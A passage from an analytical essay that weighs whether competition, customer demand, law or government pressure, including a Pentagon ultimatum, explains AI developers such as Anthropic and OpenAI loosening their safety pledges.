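Competition alone can make a pledge too expensive to keep, so a developer that loosens a safeguard may not be responding to any audience's taste. In the one-audience example, the developer keeps its word only while doing so costs less than 9 per period. A pause that lets rivals take most of its customers could easily cost more than that, even if everyone who pays the developer would prefer a pause. The reasons that Anthropic and OpenAI gave concern competition and do not include customers wanting fewer safeguards.

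The two explanations predict different responses to a rule binding all developers. If competition drove the change, the rule should restore the pledge, and the developer should welcome it. If a permissive audience drove the change, the developer would lose that audience's money under the rule and should resist it. Anthropic's new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, and both companies have called for common rules. That fits the competitive explanation, but companies risk little by recommending a rule, so support for a specific bill with penalties would be better evidence.

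Limits that a firm adopts because of a law differ from those it adopts because of public anger, since laws apply only within borders and take effect on known dates. X, for example, blocks certain images only where they are illegal. If public anger were the cause, the block would apply where the angry customers lived, whatever the local law.

Direct pressure from government is harder to separate from reputation when the official is also a customer. Hegseth threatened Anthropic's other business, whereas an ordinary customer who wanted looser terms would have bought from somebody else. If developers had loosened their terms just before a deadline like his and restored them after a change of officials, the threat would be the more likely cause. Anthropic's revised policy took effect on the day of the ultimatum, but it concerned training, which Hegseth had not asked about. The policy, with its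 new reports, reviews and appendices, would also have taken more than a day to write. But the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic since the autumn, so the timing alone doesn't rule out some influence.
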